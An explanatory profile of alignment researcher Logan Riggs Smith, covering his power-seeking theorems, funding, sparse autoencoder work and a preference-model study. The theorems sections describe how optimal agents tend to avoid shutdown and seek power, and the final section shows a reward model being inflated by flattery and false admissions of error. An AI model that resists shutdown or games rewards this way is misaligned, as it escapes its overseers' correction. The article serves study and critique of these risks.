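# Logan Riggs Smith: from power-seeking theory to empirical interpretability

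## Logan Riggs Smith's career, change of direction and funding

Logan Riggs Smith is an independent researcher in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He began with mathematical theory as a student at Mississippi State University, where he worked with Alex Turner on theorems showing that, in certain environments, gaining or keeping power is the best course of action under most goals. He turned to practical projects in 2022, and in 2023 he co-authored a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to language models. These small networks split a model's internal numbers into readable parts. By late 2025 he had taken up tensor networks, models built only from multiplications and sums, which he considers easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks.

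His work appears under several names. He signed the power-seeking papers "Logan Smith", and his grants from the Long-Term Future Fund are also under that name. He is "Logan Riggs" on the interpretability papers and the Effective Altruism Forum, and "elriggs" on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research first appears. His profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, is under his full name, Logan Riggs Smith.

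| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Power-seeking theorems with Turner |
| Late 2021 | Group study weeks on corrigibility and interpretability |
| January 2022 | Grant for language-model tools to help alignment researchers |
| Spring 2022 | Proposals to persuade capabilities researchers to change field |
| September 2022 | Grant for shard theory, on how rewards shape an agent's values |
| 2022–2023 | Turn to sparse autoencoders; joint paper in 2023 |
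| Late 2025 | First results on tensor-network language models |

### Terms from decision theory and interpretability

The power-seeking work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice made of states, actions and the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. In a walk through a town, for example, each junction is a state, each street leading out of it is an action, and the street map supplies the rules. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. A hungry walker might put 10 on the market square and 0 everywhere else, while a tired one would put the 10 on a park bench. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible under a given reward function. A faultless navigation app has an optimal policy for every destination, since it gives the right turn at each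 junction, including junctions the walker reaches by mistake. Turner and Smith kept the map fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which places on the map are useful for many different reward functions.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, whereas ordinary testing only checks the network's outputs. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. A feature is a direction or component inside the network that stands for something a person can name. For example, a screen stores each colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. None of the three stands for yellow, but raising red and green together makes a colour yellower, so yellow is a direction in the space of the three numbers.

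### The transition of 2022

Smith was interested in interpretability before anyone paid him to study it. In late 2021 he invited LessWrong readers to spend a week together on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it. In his announcement, *Solve Corrigibility Week*, he set up a shared document for past work and new tasks and thanked Turner for reviewing the draft. A commenter objected that LessWrong had no way of agreeing that anyone had solved a problem. Smith replied with examples of progress, the first of which was Turner's formal work on impact and power-seeking, so he still counted the theory as a success at that point.

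The next topic was interpretability. In *Solving Interpretability Week* he asked readers which frameworks or projects would advance it. He also shared a lesson from the first week, when his open call for people to work with had failed and he had met only those he messaged directly.

Smith's first project of 2022 was to create language-model tools that would aid alignment research "through feedback and content generation". The Long-Term Future Fund granted him $40,000 for it in January, according to an April 2023 report on the fund's grants since the start of 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund pools donations for work on humanity's long-term future, and much of its money goes to AI safety. It also funded closely related work by two other people. Jan Kirchner received $10,000 in May for "Language Models as Tools for Alignment", a project within AI Safety Camp, a programme in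 which newcomers do research in teams. Jacques Thibodeau received $22,000 in June to continue a camp project that was building a dataset of alignment writing and a tool to speed up research. Kirchner, Smith and Thibodeau are the first three of five authors on a 2022 paper, *Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis*, which collects the field's literature and uses machine learning to map its topics.

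Smith set out a wider list of projects in March 2022, in *Some (potentially) fundable AI Safety Ideas*. The post closely matches his other writing. Its case for an AI safety conference relies on a passage from the rules of NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, and Smith quoted the same passage in a signed comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's author had also dealt with the Long-Term Future Fund and belonged to a group making language-model tools. Smith proposed literature reviews for about ten research agendas, updated at least every six months, and prizes for alignment problems that are easy to state but hard to solve. He also wanted to pay people to comment on alignment posts with the help of a language model. The comments would be useful in themselves, and the toolmakers would learn from daily use what to improve. He recognized that the scheme could also produce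 a flood of nitpicking comments that wasted researchers' time.

Smith's most ambitious idea was to persuade capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, to work on alignment. He called this "double good" because it would add a person to alignment and remove one from capabilities. He planned to write down a minimal set of core arguments and a script of questions, then rehearse on people in the effective altruism community who did not accept the case for alignment. He would use street epistemology, which involves asking people how they came to their beliefs instead of lecturing them. He also wanted to coach people in alignment who had never raised the subject with their friends at AI companies.

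The first replies were friendly. One commenter had expected techniques that exploit people's biases to work best, but now favored mutual understanding and considered Smith much better suited to the task than they had a week earlier. Another was surveying top mathematicians on how much money it would take for them to work on AI safety. Smith worried that outsiders would lack well-specified problems in their own fields, so someone would first have to translate alignment questions into, for example, number theory.

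A collaborator whom Smith had recruited then posted a more sweeping version on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposing to recruit all capabilities researchers into safety until somebody solved alignment. In a long and severe reply, one critic pointed out that the field, counting engineers, had hundreds of thousands of people, and that several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Researchers might also find an organised campaign of private conversations strange, or even unethical. The critic added that returns to research may be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same gain. If so, someone who moves from a very large field to a very small one helps the small field a good deal and barely slows the large one, and safety programmes should recruit wherever they find the most receptive audience.

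Riggs disputed the head count. In his model, a few companies and top universities make 80% of the progress and fewer than 1,000 people drive general capabilities, so persuading those people, or whoever directs their research, would have a high impact. He gave no source for either figure, though the argument depends heavily on them. Under a logarithmic law (with natural logarithms), removing 100 people from a field of 100,000 lowers the total by about 0.001, while removing them from a field of 1,000 lowers it by about 0.105, a hundred times as much. The critic agreed that a smaller target made the plan more feasible, but doubted that better arguments would overcome the pay, status and enjoyment that kept researchers where they were. The critic also advised him to find out why earlier attempts had failed, and to be ready for events that might make researchers easier to persuade, such as an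 accident or a startling advance.

Smith liked the idea of waiting for such moments, and said he was already talking to Vael Gates, whom the fund was paying to study how AI researchers perceive safety. He conceded that good arguments are not always enough and that a badly run campaign could do harm, which was his reason for practising on "lower stakes people" first. He wanted to produce a document with the best arguments, the common counter-arguments, and advice to be kind, not to use metaphors as arguments and not to hold a debate among ten people.

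People persuaded to work on alignment would also need places in training programmes, and Smith thought the field was failing to provide enough of them. He recalled that MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for alignment, had taken about 30 of 500 applicants (6%), and that AI Safety Camp had taken 40 of 200 (20%). He had spoken to one rejected camp applicant whom he considered very good. When answering the objection that alignment could not absorb a rush of newcomers, he proposed expanding the programmes and giving people quick feedback on their proposals. He added that no course taught people how to do great research unless it included a mentor.

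By September 2022 Smith was working on shard theory, a research programme associated with Turner. Bergal and colleagues list a second $40,000 grant to Smith, a six-month stipend for "continued work" on how an agent's inner values form under outer reward schedules. The fund had paid Turner in 2020 to study when AI designs seek power, and by 2023 it was backing a Turner-led team that worked on steering language models through their activations. Smith and Turner, his former co-author, therefore followed similar paths from power-seeking through shard theory to the internals of neural networks.

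### What he has said about his choice of subject

Smith gives no reason for leaving the power-seeking theory in any of these posts, comments and profiles. His short biography on Manifund comes closest to explaining the change. It begins with the sparse autoencoder paper in 2023, and he writes that he has pursued "ambitious mech interp ever since", meaning the complete reverse-engineering of a network. He adds that he recently came across tensor-based language models that perform about as well as ordinary ones and are easier to interpret, and that he considers them one of the most underrated research directions. The biography doesn't mention the theorems or the outreach of 2022.

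He explained the move to tensor networks more fully in late 2025, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Sparse autoencoders work on activations, which depend on the inputs a researcher tries. With a tensor network, he argued, researchers can study the weights directly, and the weights apply to every input. They can also combine the layers mathematically to see structure that spans the whole network.

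He then described how this might reduce the danger from AI. He doubted that companies would use tensor networks for their leading models if these performed much worse, say by 50%. He noted, however, that some tasks require more reliability than others: a failure does little harm when a model writes a mathematical proof that people can check, but it matters more when a model drives a car. If researchers could interpret tensor networks completely, which he called debatable but leaned towards believing, companies could train small, specialised ones for the tasks that demand reliability. If these made enough money, investment might shift towards them and away from unreliable general-purpose systems.

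The whole argument depends on complete interpretation being achievable, and its last step is a guess about markets. It shares an aim with Smith's outreach in 2022, though he does not make the connection himself. Both were meant to draw effort away from general capabilities, the outreach by persuading researchers and the later plan by giving investors something more profitable to build.

### Grants and independent status

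Most of the documented money came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) write in the fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, that the fund had supported Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. Taken literally, that makes $160,000 in total, or $80,000 a year. For comparison, the twelve-month research stipends the fund approved in September 2022 ranged from $25,000 to $180,000.

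Smith wrote in *Some (potentially) fundable AI Safety Ideas* that the fund asked him for a range of funding when he applied. His minimum was enough to survive on even after a couple of weeks in an American hospital, and his maximum was "probably way too much money". He received something in between. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he started from 30% below an industry salary. He also thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes that an employer would otherwise pay. Applicants without a reputation had to show some evidence of ability, and Smith advised anyone who wanted to write literature reviews to draft one and ask for money to write more.

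Recipients had a lot of freedom once they had the money. Habryka worried that some people might apply because they expected little supervision and could get by without much visible progress. He was also willing to fund research whose direction he disagreed with. He had never been excited by Turner's work on power-seeking, but he ranked the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years because Turner had found more of interest there than Habryka had expected. Smith seems to have had similar freedom, so the official purpose of a grant is a poor guide to what he was doing at the time. Zhang and colleagues still describe his $40,000 as a stipend for language-model tools, the purpose of the January 2022 grant, but then devote the entry to his sparse autoencoder results.

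Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the entry, judged that the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic was some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, while disclaiming expertise in the field. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, and thought that only Anthropic's study, published at about the same time, gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and included both opinions.

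Grants for this kind of work then became harder to get from the fund. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted half of the applications that passed its first screening, but over the following eleven months it accepted 23.7%. It also raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability by what Zhang called a mild to moderate amount, reasoning that other funders and employers had moved into the field, partly thanks to the success of its own grantees.

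By late 2025 Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS, was also funding Smith. He thanks it in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* for funding him while he did the work. The experiments cost about $500 in total for rented time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. His Manifund profile has a balance of zero and no pending offers. On a May 2026 paper about measuring the similarity of tensor networks, he gives his affiliation as "Independent".

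Smith does not say in these posts and profiles why he works on grants rather than for an employer. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the other independent researchers whom the fund paid to study sparse autoencoders. In 2023 Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's managers, assessed an application from a different interpretability researcher. He thought that people are generally more productive inside an organisation and urged the applicant to look for a job at one, but he recommended the grant anyway because so few such jobs were available.

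## The power-seeking theorems, 2019 to 2021

Smith and Turner studied whether most goals make it optimal for an agent to gain power and avoid shutdown. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro conjectured that capable, goal-directed systems would have reason to do both. His conjecture became known as instrumental convergence, the claim that some actions, such as avoiding shutdown, help with a wide range of goals. An AI system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of producing blue pixels on a webcam could both benefit from more computers, though neither goal is about computers.

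Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate others. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the matter without assuming any instincts, by asking whether the structure of a Markov decision process (MDP) could by itself make power useful for most goals.

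### The POWER formula

The paper treats power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Its formal measure, written POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word, captures how well an agent in a given state could do on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V(s, γ) − E[X])

Here s is the agent's current state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. V(s, γ) is the average optimal value, meaning the largest discounted total that any policy could earn from s, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. E[X] is the expected reward of one state. The formula subtracts it because the agent collects its current state's reward whatever it does next. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the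 total into an average reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

In one of the paper's examples, each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A single state is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two states 2/3, and the best of three 3/4. Suppose an agent has to spend one step in a waiting state before it chooses among three end states, where it will stay forever. If the discount rate is γ, the waiting step has weight 1 − γ and an expected reward of 1/2. All the later steps together have weight γ and an expected reward of 3/4. The agent's POWER is therefore (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that can choose between two end states immediately has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate. The delayed choice gives more POWER when γ is above 2/3, because the agent is then patient enough to gain more from the third option than it loses by waiting.

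POWER is lowest for an agent with no choices, where it equals the expected reward of one state, and highest for an agent that can move to any state in one step and stay there.

One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Power-seeking is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent can seek POWER at one step and not at the next. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), which explains the paper informally, gives the example of a clown who gains POWER by stealing millions of dollars from organised crime, then loses it by burning the money. Optimal agents usually gather options in order to use one of them, so they do not hoard POWER forever.

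### What most goals favour

Predicting what agents will do requires another quantity, the probability that an action is optimal under a randomly drawn reward function. In Turner's example, an agent can take some candy now, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If rewards are drawn uniformly, taking the candy is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6, where γ is the discount factor. This probability is about one half when the agent barely cares about the future and falls toward one third as γ approaches 1, where waiting is optimal for about two thirds of reward functions.

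The same reasoning applies to games. Turner describes a tic-tac-toe position with six possible moves. Five end the game immediately, and the sixth keeps five other final boards reachable. If each of the ten final boards is equally likely to have the highest reward, a patient agent should play the sixth move for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%.

The April 2020 version of the paper has a similar result for a small grid world from a standard AI textbook. An agent that cares enough about the future avoids the shutdown state under 10/11 of reward functions, because it can settle permanently in any of eleven states and shutdown has a 1/11 chance of being the best of them.

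This result assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same probability distribution. Shutdown is therefore as likely as any other state to have the highest reward, but a designer who wanted an agent to accept shutdown could give shutdown a high reward. The fraction also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world, so a grid with 101 places to settle would give 100/101 without adding any evidence about AI.

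Turner's original post claimed more broadly that optimal policies tend to seek power in general. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misread one of his own results, and he corrected the claim. The final paper includes a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two routes. The first leads to a state from which it can reach three end states, and the second to a state from which it can reach only two of these, but more directly. With uniformly distributed rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, so the first is better on average. But for two thirds of reward functions, the best end state is one of the two that both routes reach, so the agent does better to take the second, more direct route.

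### The symmetry argument of 2021

The 2021 NeurIPS version no longer requires rewards to be identically distributed. It starts from any reward function and considers its permutations, which are all the ways of rearranging its values among the states.

Suppose going left leads to end state A, going right offers a choice between end states B and C, and the three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two give the 10 to A and four give it to B or C, so going right is optimal twice as often as going left.

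Exchanging the rewards of A and B turns any assignment that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better. Different assignments remain different after the exchange, so every assignment that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. Therefore, at least as many assignments favour the right as the left.

Turner and colleagues extend this to larger environments. Some actions lead to a set of options that contains a copy of the options behind another action, meaning a set that matches them once the states are relabelled. In that case, for any reward function, at least half of the ways to permute its rewards among the states make the first action at least as good as the second. This count includes ties, and if every state has the same reward, all the permutations are ties. If the first action also offers an extra option that would be best for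 some goal, the same guarantee does not hold in reverse.

The paper proves this in two forms. One holds at every discount rate but requires the agent's possible paths to match step by step, a condition few environments satisfy. The other, the main theorem, covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. It applies much more widely because it compares only the states or loops of states where the agent could end up.

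The result covers shutdown because a shutdown state has no exit. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghost therefore tends to be optimal even for reward functions that have nothing to do with the game's score. The paper also suggests that a robot will tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options. If the robot's goal has nothing to do with the vase, however, the two choices are tied, and it can break the vase without losing reward.

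### Smith's part in the paper

Smith began as a programmer on the project. In the second version, from January 2020, Turner was the only author and thanked Smith for a codebase for exploring the power of states. By the third version, in April, Smith was the second author. He remained second in the final author list, followed by Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli.

Turner described Smith's contribution most fully in the acknowledgements of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He wrote that Smith had spent "an enormous amount of time" writing Mathematica code to calculate POWER and the probability that an action is optimal in small environments, "saving me from computing many quintuple integrations by hand". The integrals arise because POWER averages over the possible rewards of every state, so each state adds a variable to integrate over.

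The final paper still uses the code. Its two-route counterexample depends on calculated POWER values, and a footnote there points to a repository under the name "loganriggs". The paper does not specify how the authors divided the rest of the work, and neither it nor Turner's post credits Smith with any of the proofs.

### What the theorems show about AI

Turner and colleagues warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They also left open the question of when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. They counted every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. They responded that it may be hard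 to find permutations that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The conclusions also depend on how the modeller describes the environment. Suppose an agent always has the same number of actions, and the description of each state includes a record of every action so far. Each action then leads to its own branch of possible futures, and all the branches have the same shape. No action offers more options than another, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, although the physical situation has not changed. Excluding goals that depend on such a record, on the grounds that nobody would give them to an agent, requires a judgment about which goals are likely, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

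John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed Turner's post and considered its notion of power basically correct. His main objection was that an MDP of this kind treats the whole world as a single object with no separate parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. In a strategy game, a few resource counts determine what players can do in the long run, which explains why they all compete for the same things. Turner agreed.

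Another commenter noted that the theorem could sound reassuring if Turner presented it differently, because an agent that keeps its options open avoids irreversible changes, as people would want a safe system to do. Turner replied that agents keep their options open only until they use them. In an environment shaped like a branching tree, most goals favour the branch with the most endpoints, but every agent finishes at one endpoint with no options left.

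*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024), examines what the theorems add to the case that AI could cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, Turner and colleagues establish something about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but would need a further argument to show that humans would lose control.

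Thorstad also objects that almost nothing about designers follows from the theorems. Most permutations of a good reward function may be bad, but nobody proposes to choose one at random, so the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment. He allows that choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but says that someone has to argue for this. The paper argues for it only briefly, so the objection is serious.

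Thorstad's other objections concern threats that might have simple technical fixes, agents that lack moral understanding or motivation, and models that make agents clever enough to defeat humanity but otherwise very simple. He thinks simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is a poor model of an agent that clever. This is less of a problem for Turner and colleagues than for some other theorists, because an optimal policy can be as sophisticated as its environment allows, and their theorem concerns what the agent does, not how it thinks. The objection about morality is harder to answer. A reward function can include moral concerns, but permuting it scrambles them, so a result about most permutations is little evidence about how an agent would behave if its designers succeeded in giving it good values.

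### Beyond optimal policies

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Smith did not co-author, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality. They considered any procedure that makes decisions according to adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and called it retargetable if changing the settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

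Suppose that Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, depending on the values assigned to them. If a setting of these values sends him to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's keeps him alive. At least twice as many settings therefore lead to survival as to death. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n such swaps, all producing different settings, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. The 2021 paper had left open whether more symmetries make the tendency stronger, and this result shows that they do.

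The condition is broad enough that a procedure that picks an outcome at random meets it, since more of the outcomes involve survival. A procedure that always walks into the ghost does not meet it. But a random procedure has no goals, so "seeking" power means much less here than in the arguments about catastrophe.

The paper's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that can aim for any of them will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room, whatever its reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores the game better, is probably much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, so the tendency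 to seek power could grow with capability.

Turner later became critical of how the original theory was presented. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that he still considered the post beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward and expected it to harm readers' intuitions. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, but in practice reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the trained network need not pursue reward at all. Turner made an exception for the 2022 paper, which he said treated reward functions more realistically.

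That paper contains the best reply to his criticism. The argument works even if a trained system does not want reward, as long as different reward functions produce systems with different goals. Turner and Tadepalli thought this likely and compared it to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. But they presented this as speculation, and the argument still counts all settings equally, so it does not answer Thorstad's point about designers.

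The theorems answer LeCun and Zador by showing that an agent can have good reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, because shutdown closes off so many other outcomes. They don't establish how often real systems will act on such reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analysed the power-seeking claim in a more abstract decision-theoretic framework and concluded, with similar caution, that it contains at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

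Smith's own favourable comment on the theory, from late 2021, predates Turner's note.

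## Sparse autoencoders and the search for readable features, 2022 to 2025

By 2023 Smith had turned from theorems about idealised agents to experiments on small language models, aiming to identify the features in their activations. Researchers cannot do this by labelling neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activation, one at a time, because a single neuron responds to unrelated things. This happens because a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

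### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features: French text, computer code and dates. Its activation is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Only two directions on a plane can be at right angles, but the network can space three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. French is then (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and dates are (−0.5, −0.87), so the first neuron responds to all three.

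When only one feature is present, the direction of the activation identifies it. But if French and code are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and measuring it along either feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent at any given moment.

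A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It first encodes an activation by measuring it along every direction in a learned dictionary and adding a learned offset to each result. It then sets negative results to zero, which leaves a few active features, each with a strength. Finally, it multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to minimise a loss:

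loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and the c's are the feature strengths. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose weight α the researcher chooses.

The activation (2, 0), for example, represents French at strength 2. With no offsets, encoding gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negatives to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which rebuild (2, 0) exactly. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all from the penalty. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but their penalty is 0.5. The explanation with one feature therefore has the lower loss. The penalty also makes an SAE slightly understate the strength of features. Here, a strength of 1.95 adds a small error but lowers the total loss to 0.1975.

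### From toy data to Smith's first features

Sparse coding was decades old in neuroscience when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried it on artificial activations in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and published this interim report in December so that others could build on it quickly. They generated data from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and checked whether an SAE could find them. To their slight surprise, it recovered nearly all of them when the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. A dictionary up to eight times too large still worked well.

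The results from their own small language model looked different enough from those on toy data that they called for more experiments. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, they proposed training two separately and comparing them.

LessWrong's index of posts on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lists two replications from June 2023, one on toy data and one on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. At the time, Smith was developing code for the method with Hoagy Cunningham. On 5 July he published *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. A monosemantic feature responds to only one thing. Smith had trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and kept the features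 that two separately trained SAEs had in common. In one example, the activation at the end of "Let u be f(8). Let w" came out as 4 times a feature for the letter w plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name.

His main case study was a feature for the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. He tried to disprove this interpretation by putting every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary in front of a test phrase. Words related to money, such as "sold", reduced the feature's strength, as expected if it detects mathematics. The feature drew on perhaps 60 neurons, so Smith had not simply rediscovered a single readable neuron. He then spent about two minutes on each of the 70 best-matched features. Many of the poorly matched ones were "dead", meaning they almost never activated.

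Later that month, in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, he reported finding more than 3,000 features in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Most responded to single words, but others responded to German, surnames, or the layout of Stack Exchange pages. He had not yet compared the features with any baseline.

In 2025 Smith cited "a clearly positional feature", one that responds to a token's place in the text, from his first post on SAE features. The most likely match is in the residual-stream post, under the heading "Beginning & End of First Sentence?". He wrote that it recurred across many layers and model sizes, but said he had not studied it rigorously.

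### The 2023 paper

In September 2023, the group compared SAEs with alternative methods in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They trained the SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Each run took less than an hour on one GPU.

They measured readability with an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five text excerpts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on ten other excerpts, half of them highly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions were no use. Scores for the first five features in layer 1 of Pythia-70M ranged from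 0.57, for one that responded mainly to the number 5, to −0.11, for one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

On average, SAE features scored much higher in the early layers than single neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 SAE features scored about the same as ICA directions. In the last layer, they scored barely higher than the alternatives. The authors suggested that later features may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure ignored.

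The researchers also ran a causal test, because a good description of a feature does not show that the model uses it. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the feature strengths. They copied these into the original run, a few features at a time, until the model's predictions resembled those for the Vanessa version. In layer 11, this took fewer and smaller changes with SAE features than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage over PCA.

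The SAEs also lost information. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Results outside the residual stream were mixed, and many features were dead. The authors tried to trace features from one layer to the next through the model's weights but found no meaningful connections. Smith's later work on tensor networks returns to that problem.

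Smith was one of three equal contributors, with Cunningham and Aidan Ewart. The paper has no breakdown of who did what, but its case studies use some of the same checks as his July posts, such as removing a feature and seeing which predictions change. The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has a different author order and lists Smith as "Logan Smith".

Smith has called it the first SAE paper and elsewhere, more accurately, one of the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues credit Zeyu Yun and others, who applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021, and the Conjecture report, which used the same kind of autoencoder and whose lead author, Lee Sharkey, joined their paper. The paper came before Anthropic's better-known *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer transformer and reached LessWrong on 5 October 2023, two weeks after Smith's group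 announced theirs. The group's paper therefore has a good claim to be the first full paper to train SAEs on existing language models, but not to have invented the method or been the first to use it on a language model.

Anthropic soon worked at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, including Cunningham, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models.

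### Preference models and later projects

Smith next used SAEs to look for flaws in a preference model, a type of model that companies use to help train chatbots. A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and gives each answer a reward. If it rewards the wrong things, the chatbot learns to produce them. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had already tried this approach on the small Pythia models, with advice from Smith, in *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023).

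For *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2024, Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, finding 32,000 features in each layer. Smith took the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest differences in reward and used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most. He then removed these features one at a time to measure their actual effect.

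Many of the influential features were superficial. The model penalised "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses, and rewarded thanks and admissions of error. Smith could therefore raise the reward for a correct answer about the capital of France by adding "Thank you. No problem!", or by having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but usually did not eliminate them. For example, removing the "I don't know" feature raised one answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

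The features for famous names and films led to no successful manipulation, and Smith moved this failure into the post's main findings after a commenter asked about it. The same commenter asked whether the method improved on reading highly rated answers, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess. Smith thought it could, because SAE features would show whether an edit had accidentally changed something else that affected the reward. He had not run the comparison, so the study shows that SAEs can find such flaws but not that they are needed to find them.

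Another commenter traced the flaws to the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected answer contained a web address beginning with "https://", compared with 199 where only the preferred answer did. A model that always penalised such links would therefore be right in about 83% of these pairs. Smith agreed that the data were poor and expected a ChatGPT preference model to have fewer such problems.

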